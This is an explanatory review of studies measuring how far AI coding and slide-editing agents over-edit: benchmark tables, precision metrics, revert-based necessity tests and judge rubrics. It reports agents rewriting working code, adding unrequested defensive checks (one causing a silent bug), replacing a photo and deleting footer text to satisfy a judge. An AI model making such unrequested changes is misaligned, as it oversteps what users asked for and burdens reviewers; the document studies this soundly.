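PDB-SINGLE, the main set, has 5,751 programs with one-line bugs, drawn from BigCodeBench and from the programming-contest problems in LiveCodeBench. Chai and colleagues ran nine models on it with a tolerance of 2. They instructed the models to fix only the bugs, make minimal edits and not write a new solution.

| Model on PDB-SINGLE | Programs that passed | Precision | Recall |
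|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 64.8% | 56.6% | 72.7% |
| Grok Code Fast | 58.3% | 54.6% | 66.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.0% | 51.7% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 48.4% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 79.0% | 45.0% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |

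Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex had almost the same pass rate, but their precision differed by 32 points. DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking had the highest pass rate and the second-lowest precision. Someone who chose a model by pass rate alone could therefore pick one with low precision.

Chai and colleagues removed 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine models had repaired with perfect scores, including perfect precision, so the absolute figures look worse than they would on an ordinary sample of these bugs. On the unfiltered set, every model's precision was 6 to 11 points higher, though the ranking was the same.

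PDB-WILD has 484 programs with longer bugs. In 256 of them, each bug is a block of two to four lines. The other 228 come from files in real code repositories. These files have a median length of 378 lines, and their bugs are up to 30 lines long. To check that each block was a single bug, Chai and colleagues reverted parts of it and kept only blocks where every partial fix still failed. For the longest blocks, they reverted only one line at a time. The tolerance here is 1.

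| Model on PDB-WILD | Programs that passed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 77.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.1% | 77.8% | 85.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.2% | 68.7% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 60.9% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 58.3% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 65.3% | 50.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.4% | 45.7% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 68.6% | 37.1% | 59.1% |

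Both studies include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.7 made the more targeted edits in both. Its pass rate was 11 points higher than GPT-5.5's on Zhu and colleagues' short functions but more than eight points lower on PDB-WILD, so the difference in editing style seems more stable than the difference in success. However, Opus 4.7 wrote the bugs for the repository files, so it was partly repairing its own work.

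Extra edits also cause some of the failures. Chai and colleagues inspected repairs that failed the tests despite containing some correct edits. In 39.2% of them, the model had fixed every planted bug but broken something else. Another 31.4% made no unnecessary changes but missed a bug, and the remaining 29.4% missed a bug and broke something else. This may partly explain why models that made small edits also tended to pass more tasks in Zhu and colleagues' results.

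### Retries and test feedback

Being able to run the tests might help a model make more precise repairs, because a failing test gives a clue to where the bug is. Chai and colleagues tried this on 500 of the BigCodeBench programs in PDB-SINGLE. In one setup, a model saw its own failed answers and could revise them up to three times. In another, which they call agentic, it also saw the tests and the error messages.

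Both setups raised pass rates and recall, but precision stayed level or fell. Models given the tests and error messages often had lower precision than models given only their failed answers. Higher recall means the models made more of the needed edits, so where precision stayed level, unnecessary edits grew roughly in proportion. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the highest precision of the agentic systems, at about 50%.

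Chai and colleagues conclude that models respond to a failed test by rewriting more code rather than using the result to find the fault. The procedure may encourage this because it stops as soon as the tests pass, which gives a model no occasion to remove useless edits from earlier attempts. The experiment shows that feedback about correctness does not make edits smaller. Nobody gave the models feedback about the size of their edits, which might have worked better.

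### Do the scores match human judgement?

Zhu and colleagues asked three developers, each with five to ten years' experience, to compare 100 pairs of passing repairs. Both repairs in a pair fixed the same buggy function, and the developers did not know which models had written them. For each pair, they chose which repair was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original. Excluding ties, the majority chose the repair with the smaller excess distance in 94.8% of pairs for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness. The majority chose the repair with less added complexity less often, in 72.7% and 69.2% of pairs.

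The developers were acquaintances of the researchers but not part of their group, and they mostly agreed with one another. The result is good evidence that excess distance can rank two repairs of the same function. It doesn't show how large the excess must be before a reviewer minds.

In the audit of high-excess repairs, a single annotator judged about 18% of the clear cases to be valid alternative fixes. That is too few to explain the differences between models. Even if 18% of GPT-5.5's excess came from valid alternatives and none of Claude Opus 4.7's did, GPT-5.5's score would fall only from 0.30 to about 0.25, still more than three times Claude Opus 4.7's score.

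For the Precise Debugging Benchmark, experienced Python programmers rated how targeted repairs were on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the precision scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is strong agreement, but it can't be compared directly with a percentage of pairs.

Chai and colleagues also looked at why precision was low in repairs that passed the tests and had perfect recall. In 66.8% of cases, the model had changed correct code as well as fixing the bug. Another 13.7% were correct fixes that were longer than necessary, 9.8% added redundant checks, and 7.8% rewrote the whole solution. In the remaining 1.9%, the model had fixed a real bug in the reference solution, which lowered its precision score.

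Redundant checks are much rarer here than in Zhu and colleagues' study, where defensive code appears in 64.2% of repairs. However, Zhu and colleagues labelled only very large edits, allowed several labels per repair and had not asked the models for minimal changes. Complete rewrites are also rarer than the phrase "debugging or regenerating" in the paper's subtitle suggests. When the prompt forbade new solutions, most of the excess consisted of smaller changes to lines that already worked.

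Recall is the less reliable of the two measures. A program that passes all its tests can't still contain any of the planted bugs, because each one made the tests fail. Its recall should be 1, so a model's average recall should never be lower than its pass rate. But on PDB-SINGLE, DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking had a pass rate of 79.0% and a recall of 71.2%, and GPT-5.1-Codex's recall was lower than its pass rate on both sets.

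This happens because the benchmark tests each fix separately. Suppose a model renames a variable throughout a program and uses the new name in its fix. The test version contains the fix but not the renaming, so it crashes, and the bug counts as unfixed. Chai and colleagues found that 70% of the recall errors in passing programs came from correct fixes that the matching had missed, usually because of over-editing or restructuring. A missed fix doesn't count towards precision either. Models that rewrite a lot therefore lose precision for some necessary lines as well as for the unnecessary ones, so GPT-5.1-Codex's 39.7% is probably somewhat too low.

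Both benchmarks rely on tests to decide whether a repair is correct. Chai and colleagues submitted 216 passing repairs of contest problems to LeetCode, which runs its own hidden tests and rejected only four. The rejected repairs had an average precision of 0.25, versus 0.45 for the accepted ones. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but heavily rewritten code would be more likely to contain hidden errors.

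### Planted bugs and real ones

Real bugs seldom come with a known smallest fix, and they are often harder to find than a changed operator in a ten-line function. Chai and colleagues tried to show that their bugs are realistic. They mixed 100 of them with 100 bugs from DebugBench, an older benchmark, and asked experts which had occurred naturally. The experts were right 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. But Chai and colleagues describe DebugBench as "synthetic", so the experts may have been comparing two sets of artificial bugs.

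Scores also depend on which model wrote the bugs. Average precision across the models that repaired them was 61.5% on bugs written by GPT-5.1-Codex and 49.9% on bugs written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Precision scores are therefore safe to compare only when they were measured on the same set of bugs.

There is some evidence that over-editing also happens with real bugs. Zhu and colleagues ran two small Qwen3 models on Defects4J, a collection of bugs from real Java projects. The larger one, with 14 billion parameters, had an excess of 0.105 on the repairs that passed, but it repaired only 14.9% of the bugs. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a study of real bugs introduced when developers changed working code, attributes 11.86% of the failures it classifies to "over-repair".

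One of those failures shows how defensive code can do harm. A program reads messages from a buffer, and the developers' fix added one check that at least two bytes remained before the program read a status code. The model added six checks across four read operations. Three were unnecessary because the data they protected is always there. Another made the program skip the time field if the message was cut short. The program then read part of the time as the status code and recorded a wrong position. All the tests passed because none used an incomplete message.

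Planted-bug benchmarks also do little to test whether it matters who wrote the original code. Both start from reference solutions, although Chai and colleagues had models rewrite some of these and found that precision rose by about three points. In *CROCODIL*, which uses changes from real pull requests for Rust code, four open-weight models changed up to 14% less when editing their own code than when editing another model's. The difference went in that direction in 14 of 16 pairings but was statistically significant in only seven. In one example, a model asked to edit another model's function also renamed the variable `tmp_dir` to `td`. Developers who use several models on the same project may therefore see more unnecessary changes than they would expect from a benchmark with a single source of code.

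## Whole-repository patches: larger than developers' patches, but mostly needed

Benchmarks with planted bugs mostly give the model a short piece of code. In practice, an agent more often gets a repository (all the files of a software project) and a description of a problem, and has to find the relevant code itself. Nobody knows the smallest possible fix for such a task, so researchers usually compare the agent's patch with the one that the project's developers wrote.

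Most of the material for this comparison comes from *SWE-bench* (2023), a set of tasks drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the pull request (a proposed set of changes) that resolved it. The agent sees the issue and the code from before the pull request, and hidden tests check its patch. Most researchers use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that developers hired by OpenAI checked for faults.

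### Comparing sizes

*SWE-agent* (2024), which describes an early coding agent, reports that models tended to add more lines and edit more files than developers. Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in patch size in *Refine After Generation* for 28 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of November 2025. For each successful patch, they divided the number of added and deleted lines by the number in the developers' patch, then averaged these ratios. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers. The median system changed 122% more lines and added 44% more cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through the code.

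An average of ratios gives small fixes a lot of weight. If the developers changed two lines and the agent changed 20, that task has a ratio of 10, even though 20 lines is quick to read. Some agents also leave behind tests and scripts they wrote to reproduce the bug. Luo and colleagues found such files in 320 of one system's 341 successful patches. That system changed about 150 times as many lines as the developers on average. But these files explain only part of the excess. Five systems left none in their successful patches and still changed 18% to 98% more lines than the developers.

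### Delta Residue Attribution

Goel and colleagues, at Microsoft, argue that size can't show whether the extra changes were needed. Their method, Delta Residue Attribution, looks for the "residue", the parts of a patch that the tests don't need, and traces each part to the moment the agent wrote it. It has four steps:

1. Replay the agent's edits. A program repeats them in order on the original files and notes which step last wrote or deleted each line. The researchers drop any run whose replay doesn't reproduce the submitted patch, which was 3.3% of the runs on SWE-bench Verified.
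2. Split the patch into units. A unit is a continuous block of changed lines in one file. Blocks with a single unchanged line between them count as one unit, as does a whole new file. The program sorts units into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and comments or formatting.
3. Trace each unit to the last step that touched it. Simple rules and a model judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, label that step as debugging, fixing or cleaning up.
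4. Revert each unit on its own and rerun the hidden tests, as described earlier, to see whether the patch needed it.

The resulting score, necessity precision, is the share of a patch's units that were needed. For example, suppose an online shop rejects discount codes typed in lower case, and an agent submits a patch with five units.

| Unit | Tests after reverting it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Converts the code to upper case before looking it up | One fails | Needed |
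| Saves the upper-case code with the order | One fails | Needed |
| Gives a discount of zero for an unknown code, instead of an error | All pass | Unneeded |
| Adds a line to the list of changes | All pass | Unneeded |
| Adds a test for lower-case codes | All pass | Not gradable |

Necessity precision is 2/5, or 0.4, over all five units. But the last verdict means little, because SWE-bench replaces the test files before running its own tests, so reverting a test can't make anything fail. Goel and colleagues therefore use the score for code units as their main measure, which here is 2/3, or 0.67.

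### How much of the code the tests needed

Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 successful runs of GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, with 18 models. Of these, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 were on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. The ratio was 1.09 without test files and 0.86 for code alone. The 2.33 ratio is unfair to the agents because it includes their tests but not the developers'. Every SWE-bench task comes from a pull request that also changed test files, but the benchmark stores those changes separately.

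The ratio is close to the 2.2 that Luo and colleagues found, but the extra lines seem to be different. In this study, 81.5% of the agents' patches edited a test file. In the older study, the median system had only seven successful patches with added tests or scripts, so most of its extra lines must have been elsewhere. Newer models may write more concise code, but the two studies averaged their ratios differently, so comparing them can't establish a trend.

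The agents' code had a mean necessity precision of 0.887, compared with 0.864 for the developers' patches. On DeepSWE, the figures were 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers. By this measure, the share of unneeded code was no higher in the agents' patches than in the developers'.

A score of 0.887 means that, on average, 11% of a patch's code units were unneeded. This average understates the unneeded code in larger patches, because a successful patch with only one code unit always scores 1, and half of the developers' patches have only one. Across all the agents' patches, the tests did not need 3,987 of about 15,190 code units, or 26%. The developers' share, calculated the same way, was the 33% mentioned earlier. In patches with at least two code units, agents scored about 0.75 and developers 0.73.

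Goel and colleagues count the unneeded units and all test edits together as "extra edits". On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of these were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation, and 5% comments or formatting. DeepSWE's tasks require whole features, and its patches have about six times as many units. There, 58% of the extra edits were code and 26% were tests.

Most of the unneeded code had some effect, so a reviewer can't skip it as harmless. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote short scripts that ran the changed code with and without each unit. For 89% of the 3,559 units tested, the program behaved differently, for example by raising or suppressing an error on unusual input.

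The probes adapt a technique from *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025), which generates tests that pass on either the agent's patch or the developers' patch but fail on the other. It produced such tests for 29.6% of the successful patches from three older systems. In a sample of 77 of those patches, the difference came from something the agent had added in 27.3% of cases and from something it had left out in only 5.2%. In most other cases, the two patches made the same change differently or had no change in common. One patch fixed a bug in Django, a web framework, but also repeated a line that adds an item to a list, so the list contained duplicates.

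### When agents write the unneeded code

Only 4% of the unneeded code units (154 of 3,987) came from debugging steps, in which agents try things out while they look for a bug. Before the main experiments, Goel and colleagues had predicted that these steps would account for at least 40% of unneeded units. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix and another 11% while revising it. Scratch scripts and debugging messages almost never remained in the final patch, so better cleanup after debugging would remove very little.

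Revising a fix did not raise the share of unneeded code much either. Of the code units from revisions, 29% were not needed to pass the tests, compared with 25% of those from the first fix. Luo and colleagues found that systems that revise their work repeatedly produced much larger patches, but those systems also differed in other ways.

These shares depend on the judge's labels, which no person checked. A second model, Claude Opus 5.5, gave the same label to 84.4% of 10,000 steps. Tracing each unit to the last step that touched it may also understate debugging's role, because experimental code that an agent later revised counts as part of the fix. Even so, debugging would be the main source only if the labels were wrong very often.

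### Differences between models

On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and four showed no clear difference. The three that left more were all versions of Gemini Flash. The table shows necessity precision for code units for a selection of the models.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved | Precision, SWE-bench Verified | Precision, DeepSWE |
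|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.900 | 0.790 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.4% | 0.889 | 0.749 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 0.765 | 0.748 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 0.789 | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 0.922 | 0.814 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 0.946 | 0.798 |
| Developers | n/a | 0.864 | 0.785 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code units per task and Sonnet left 0.34. The difference does not seem to come from the agent software around the model. Goel and colleagues compared several models' patches from Copilot CLI with patches from other agents, such as Claude Code, and the scores barely differed.

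Studies disagree on whether more successful models over-edit less. Zhu and colleagues found that on short functions, models that passed more tasks mostly made smaller edits. In Luo and colleagues' study, the 12 highest-ranked systems wrote slightly larger patches than the 12 lowest-ranked. Goel and colleagues found no relation on SWE-bench Verified (a Spearman correlation of −0.10), but on DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks left more unneeded code (−0.59). A possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that models that handle more cases are more likely to pass the hidden tests for a large feature, but also write code for cases that no test covers.

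### Whether added tests count as extra

Tests make up most of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified, so how much of an agent's patch is judged unrequested depends heavily on whether tests count as within scope. People who report a bug seldom ask for a test, but scope includes what a reasonable reader would infer. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, note that open-source projects commonly encourage contributors to add tests with their changes. The developers did so in every SWE-bench task. In these projects, a test for the fix is probably within scope, though someone who asks for a one-line change to a private script may not expect one.

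Merge decisions give some idea of what a project's maintainers, the people who look after it, think of a change. Haque and colleagues studied about 33,600 pull requests by five coding agents. Those with tests were larger, and for four of the agents they took longer to close. Merge rates were similar with and without tests for every agent except Devin, which had 44.1% of its pull requests merged with tests and 60.6% without.

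In other data, pull requests with tests were merged less often. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers Java and Python pull requests. Among those that changed program code, maintainers merged 62% of the ones with test changes and 77% of the ones without. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the odds of a merge were about half as high when a pull request included tests. Tests tend to come with larger changes, so these figures don't show that maintainers objected to the tests themselves. To find out, someone would have to submit the same fix with and without tests.

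The tests that agents added do seem useful. When Goel and colleagues put 1,962 small artificial bugs into the agents' patched code, these tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's hidden tests. However, unneeded code also led to more tests. In patches that contained such code, 37.8% of the test units referred to something that existed only in the unneeded code.

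Models differ so much in how often they write tests that comparing patch sizes mostly measures how many tests each model writes. GPT-6 Astra edited test files in all 400 of its patches, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in about 12% of its 367. It is therefore better to report tests separately from code, as Goel and colleagues do.

### A stricter check reverses the comparison

Hidden tests miss some of the behaviour that developers intended, so Goel and colleagues also used a stricter check. They ran the probes on the agent's full patch, the same patch without the unit, and the developers' patch. If the developers' patch behaves like the agent's full patch, the unit counts as needed after all. In the discount example, the third unit would count as needed if the developers had also replaced the error with a discount of zero.

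This check cleared 35.5% of the 3,559 probed units. Another 44.6% changed the program's behaviour in a way the developers' patch did not, and 11.5% had no effect in any probe. For the remaining 8%, the results were mixed or matched neither version.

| Share of code units that were unneeded | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests only, average per patch | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| Hidden tests only, all units together | 26% | 33% |
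| Stricter check, average per patch | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| Stricter check, all units together | 18% | 5% |

The agents' average necessity precision is 2.3 percentage points higher than the developers' when measured with the hidden tests alone. Under the stricter check, it is 4.5 points lower overall and 11 points lower in patches with at least two code units. Twelve of the 18 models then do worse than the developers, and none does better.

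The stricter check favours the developers, however, because it compares their patch with itself. Any developer unit that changes the program's behaviour automatically counts as needed. Of the 432 developer units probed, 363 passed this way. An agent's unit passes only if the developers made the same change, so a sensible addition can fail. If every change in behaviour counted as needed, the agents would be 0.8 points ahead, but that rule would also accept unrequested features.

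The study therefore doesn't settle whether agents or developers write more unneeded code. By every version of the measure, though, most of the agents' code is needed. The most direct evidence of over-generation is the 44.6% (1,586 units) that changed behaviour when the developers' patch did not, which is about a tenth of all the code units the agents wrote.

The method can also miss excess code because it reverts one unit at a time. A superfluous function and the line that calls it, for example, each make the other look needed. The opposite error, in which two units look unneeded separately but the program needs at least one of them, seems rare. When Goel and colleagues simultaneously removed every unit that the stricter check had marked as unneeded, 6,710 of 6,724 patches still passed that check.

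Large units are probably a bigger problem, because if an agent writes one necessary line in the middle of 20 unnecessary ones, the whole block counts as needed. Many of the rewrites that Zhu and colleagues describe would score well for this reason. It is somewhat reassuring that 14 of the 18 models changed fewer lines of code than the developers did.

### Needed, wanted and requested

Users may still want code that isn't needed to pass the tests, such as a check for a rare input or a new paragraph of documentation. On SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark, less than half of the developers' own code was needed to pass the tests, and it would be odd to call the rest unwanted. Goel and colleagues prepared 80 units for people to label as required or over-edited, but have no human labels yet. As a substitute, they checked whether unneeded units fell outside every function that the developers had changed,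 and 43% did. The verdicts on whether units were needed predicted which ones fell outside those functions much better than the units' size did.

Tests can also require code that the user never requested. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently. In 18.8% of them, the tests checked for functions that the task description didn't mention. In one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the description covers one problem with a function for finding roots, but the developers had fixed three problems in the same pull request and the tests cover all three. An agent must therefore fix all three to pass, and the two unrequested fixes count as needed.

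A further 35.5% of the audited tasks had tests that require a particular implementation. One requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. The audit covered only hard tasks, so these problems are probably less common in the full set. But Goel and colleagues study only successful patches, so their data would exclude any patch that did only what such a description specified.

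OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce some of the developers' patches from memory. A model that has memorized the original fix may write a smaller patch than it would for an unfamiliar project, so the results on SWE-bench Verified may somewhat understate how much larger models' patches are than developers' patches.

### Passing patches that maintainers would reject

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether patches that pass the tests were good enough to use. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models without knowing who wrote each one. They also reviewed 47 of the developers' original patches, which the projects had already merged, and approved only 68%. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly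 half of the passing AI patches.

Goel and colleagues cite this result as a reason to look beyond tests, but it does not measure over-editing. The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. "Code quality" covered verbose code, bad style and broken project conventions, and METR doesn't report verbosity separately. Another category covered patches that changed unrelated code and broke it, so it would not have included harmless unrelated changes. Some patches were rejected because they failed to solve the problem.

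METR had also removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore the projects' testing requirements, so the reviews don't show how people react to stray files or added tests. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR notes that the agents, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to feedback. Even a patch with a necessity precision of 1 could fail a maintainer's review, because the hidden tests don't check whether code follows a project's conventions.

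## Slides and web pages: replaced images, rewritten text and judge scores

Researchers who study slides and web pages rely mostly on model judges to score intent alignment, or how well the result matches what the user meant. They do so because tests that can check a repaired function can't check whether a slide still looks right, and because a request such as "make this table match the rest of the deck" has many acceptable results. Whether an unrequested change lowers the score depends on the judge's inputs and scoring instructions.

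### Target decks and two judges

*PPTArena* (Ofengenden, Man and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 PowerPoint decks with 2,125 slides and more than 1,300 edits. Each deck has one instruction, which requires on average about 13 operations across eight slides. One instruction is to match every picture to its caption, rearrange the pairs, update the slide titles and resize all the pictures to 3.2 by 2.4 inches.

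Each case has a target deck that shows the finished edit. People made 80 of the targets by hand, typically spending more than two hours on each, and a program made the other 20. GPT-5 then compared each original deck with its target and drafted a "style target", a list of requirements for that case. People checked and corrected these lists.

Two judges score the agent's deck from 0 to 5. The instruction-following judge gets lists of structural differences between the original deck, the agent's deck and the target, but no images. The visual-quality judge gets only screenshots of the agent's slides and the target slides, and rates things like alignment, layout and style.

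In one case, the user wants an agent to translate the Kazakh explanations in a French lesson into English and leave all the French unchanged. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent translated the French instead and left the Kazakh alone. PPTPilot, an agent that Ofengenden and colleagues built, handled the request correctly.

The instruction-following judge could find both of ChatGPT Agent's errors in the lists of differences. The Kazakh text is unchanged, and the French text no longer matches either the original or the target. The score should therefore be at or near 0. But an agent that did nothing would merit the same score, even though it would do less harm by leaving the French text intact. The visual judge might notice the wrong language in the screenshots, but slides with the wrong text can still be tidy and well aligned.

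Both judges could miss some unrequested changes. The benchmark's software describes each deck in two formats and gives the instruction-following judge only the description that changed more. A stray change that appears only in the other description would not reach that judge. The software also passes slides that look very similar to the target, so a slide on which the agent reworded one phrase may never reach the visual judge.

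Ofengenden and colleagues do describe some over-generation by PPTPilot, which sometimes edits the slide master, the template that controls many slides at once, when the user asked to change a single slide. They give this as one reason ChatGPT Agent, which works through PowerPoint's own interface, did better on changes to a deck's structure. On a harder subset of 25 decks, ChatGPT Agent scored 2.00 for following such instructions and PPTPilot scored 1.47, although only three of those decks involved structural changes. Another system, PPTAgent, scored 0 on every case in the subset because its output differed so much from the original decks.

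### Current scores

The project's website, PPTArena (2026), converts the scores to percentages and now uses GPT-6.2 Sol as the judge for nearly all systems. The table shows results on all 100 decks for selected models, each running in a coding agent.

| Model | Instruction following | Visual quality | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 79.0 | 66.0 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78.2 | 64.6 | 71.4 |
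| GPT-6.2 Astra | 76.2 | 62.2 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.4 | 58.6 | 66.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.2 | 53.4 | 62.8 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 53.2 | 40.4 | 46.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 46.0 |

A score of 79.0 for instruction following corresponds to 3.95 out of 5. The model could have lost points by skipping requested edits, getting them wrong or making edits that nobody requested, and the leaderboard doesn't separate these.

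Cases with no scored output also count as zero, which probably explains why GLM-5.2 averages 54.8 on the harder subset but only 46.0 on the full set. A low score can therefore reflect frequent failures to deliver a usable deck rather than careless editing.

The percentages are not comparable with the paper's scores, for which GPT-5.2 was the main judge. PPTPilot led the paper's full benchmark with 2.57 for instruction following and 2.69 for visual quality.

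### One replaced photograph, several scores

Suppose a user asks an agent to change the title of a slide. The agent writes the new title correctly but also replaces the slide's photograph with another of equal quality. The table gives plausible scores for this slide under five kinds of judge instruction.

| What the judge rates | Plausible score |
|---|---|
| Whether the title is correct | 10 out of 10 |
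| How good the edited slide looks | 8 out of 10 |
| Points for the title, minus a deduction for the photo | 8 out of 10 |
| Completion and scope together | 3 or 4 out of 5 |
| Completion and preservation separately, keeping the lower score | 3 out of 10 |

The first two judges have no basis for penalising the new photo. A judge that rates only the look of the finished slide cannot detect that the photo was replaced.

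Gandhi and colleagues use the deduction approach in their benchmark of 120 PowerPoint tasks based on 12 files. An early version was also called PPTArena, but the two projects are separate. Each task has its own rubric, which also gives partial credit for intermediate steps and subtracts points for poor appearance. The best agents that operate PowerPoint by clicking and typing succeeded on 45% of the tasks, compared with 80% for people. With this scoring, the size of the deduction determines how much the photo affects the score. A total of 8 could also mean that the agent did most of a longer job and changed nothing else.

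*ACE* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that edits slide decks, and uses a judge to score instruction following from 0 to 5. This single score covers both completion and scope. Its prompt has the judge check whether the agent made the required changes and whether its edits are "scoped only to what the instruction asks". But the scale mentions extra changes only for a score of 5, which requires "no extra edits". A 4 requires all the requested changes to be present and mostly correct, with only a tiny inaccuracy.

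The replaced photo therefore rules out a 5, but the scale doesn't specify how much lower the score should be. One judge might treat the photo as a small flaw and give a 4, while another might follow the instruction to choose the lower score when uncertain and give a 3 or less.

The difference between a 3 and a 4 matters because the same judge guides ACE's editing. If the score is below 4, the agent receives the judge's criticism and tries again, up to three attempts in total. At 4 or above, the agent stops, so an edit with an unrequested photo could reach the user without any attempt to restore the old one.

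Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoVis*, score instruction-following and unrequested changes separately. InfoVis is a model that generates and edits slides as images, and its benchmark includes 584 editing tasks. GPT-4.1 receives the instruction and the slide before and after the edit, and gives two scores from 0 to 10. The first, "Editing Success", rates how well the model carried out the instruction. The second is confusingly named "Overediting", since a 10 means that the model changed only the intended parts and a 0 means that it needlessly changed or damaged the slide.

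The lower of the two scores becomes the slide's "semantic consistency". If the photo example gets a 10 for success and a 3 for overediting, its semantic consistency is 3, whereas the average would have been 6.5. GPT-4.1 also rates the presentation quality of the edited slide without seeing the original. The final score is the square root of the product of semantic consistency and presentation quality. With a presentation quality of 8, the slide gets √(3 × 8), or 4.9. If the agent had left the photo alone, the slide would have received √(10 × 8), or 8.9.

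Wang and colleagues adapted this scheme from VIEScore, a 2024 framework for judging generated images. Because the scheme takes the lower score, a model cannot make up for a damaged slide by following the instruction well. It also cannot score well by leaving the slide untouched, as it could if only preservation were reported.

### What the InfoVis scores can and cannot show

The best image models score very highly on semantic consistency, with GPT-Image-2 averaging 9.80 and Nano-Banana-2 averaging 9.70. InfoVis averaged 9.13. Each slide's semantic consistency score is the lower of its success and preservation scores, so GPT-Image-2 must have averaged at least 9.80 on both.

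The low scores are harder to interpret. Qwen-Image-2 averaged 4.96, which could mean that it often ignored the instruction, often changed the rest of the slide, or did some of each. The judge scores the two separately, but the main results report only the lower score.

Averages also don't show how often a model replaced a picture or rewrote a paragraph without being asked. GPT-Image-2's 9.80 could come from slight damage to most slides, or from a score of 0 on one slide in 50 and perfect scores on the rest. A user would probably care more about the second pattern. Kim and colleagues' Over-edit rate is closer to a count because it records which slides contain unrequested changes. Checks that compare a file object by object can come closer still, as work on Word documents shows.

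Training can have a large effect on semantic consistency. Wang and colleagues started with an image model that scored 5.98. Its score fell to 1.60 after further training only on generating slides from text, and rose to 7.87 after training on a mixture of generation and editing. Because of the lower-score rule, we can't tell whether the drop came from redrawing slides, as might be expected after training only on making new ones, or from failing to carry out the edits.

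### Whether a reference punishes good designs

Jang and colleagues object to comparing an edit with a single target deck. They argue that design has no unique right answer, so an agent that chooses a different but equally good layout can lose points for not matching the target. In one example, a task asks for boards of photographs. Both ACE and a competing agent produced boards that looked unlike the reference, but Jang and colleagues consider them valid.

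How serious this problem is depends on the style target. In one of PPTArena's cases, the agent has to add a source line to a slide, and the style target allows any sensible position near the bottom. In another, the agent has to straighten three photographs, and the style target lists exact positions and sizes. An agent could produce a neat row but fail to match that target because it left slightly wider gaps between the photos.

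ACE's instruction-following judge works without a target deck. A program compares the agent's deck with the original and lists everything the agent added, removed or modified. The judge receives this list and a summary of the original slides, and assesses whether the changes carry out the instruction. If the list includes changes to pictures or other visual elements, the judge also receives images of the edited slides.

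Comparing the agent's deck with the original, rather than with a target deck, helps detect over-generation. Suppose a user wants two charts to be the same size. In the target deck, both are eight centimetres wide. The agent makes both nine centimetres wide and also changes the colour of a heading. Its deck differs from the target in three ways, two of which are harmless. Compared with the original, it has two resized charts, which the user requested, and one recoloured heading, which the user did not request.

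The disadvantage is that the judge has to work out the scope from the instruction alone. In a case adapted from PPTArena, the agent had to apply the first slide's design (a cream background, a centred company header and horizontal rules) to slides 2 to 9. The judge gave the first attempt a 3 and criticised the agent for not fully applying the layout, leaving old footer text in place and moving some content to where it didn't fit well. The agent then removed the footers and refitted the content, and the score rose to 4.

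Removing the footers was right if the user wanted every slide to follow the first one exactly. But if the footers contained sources or dates, the user may have wanted to keep them. A target deck would at least show how one person would have handled the footers. Here, the agent deleted text because of how the judge interpreted the instruction, and the same judge then gave the result a higher score.

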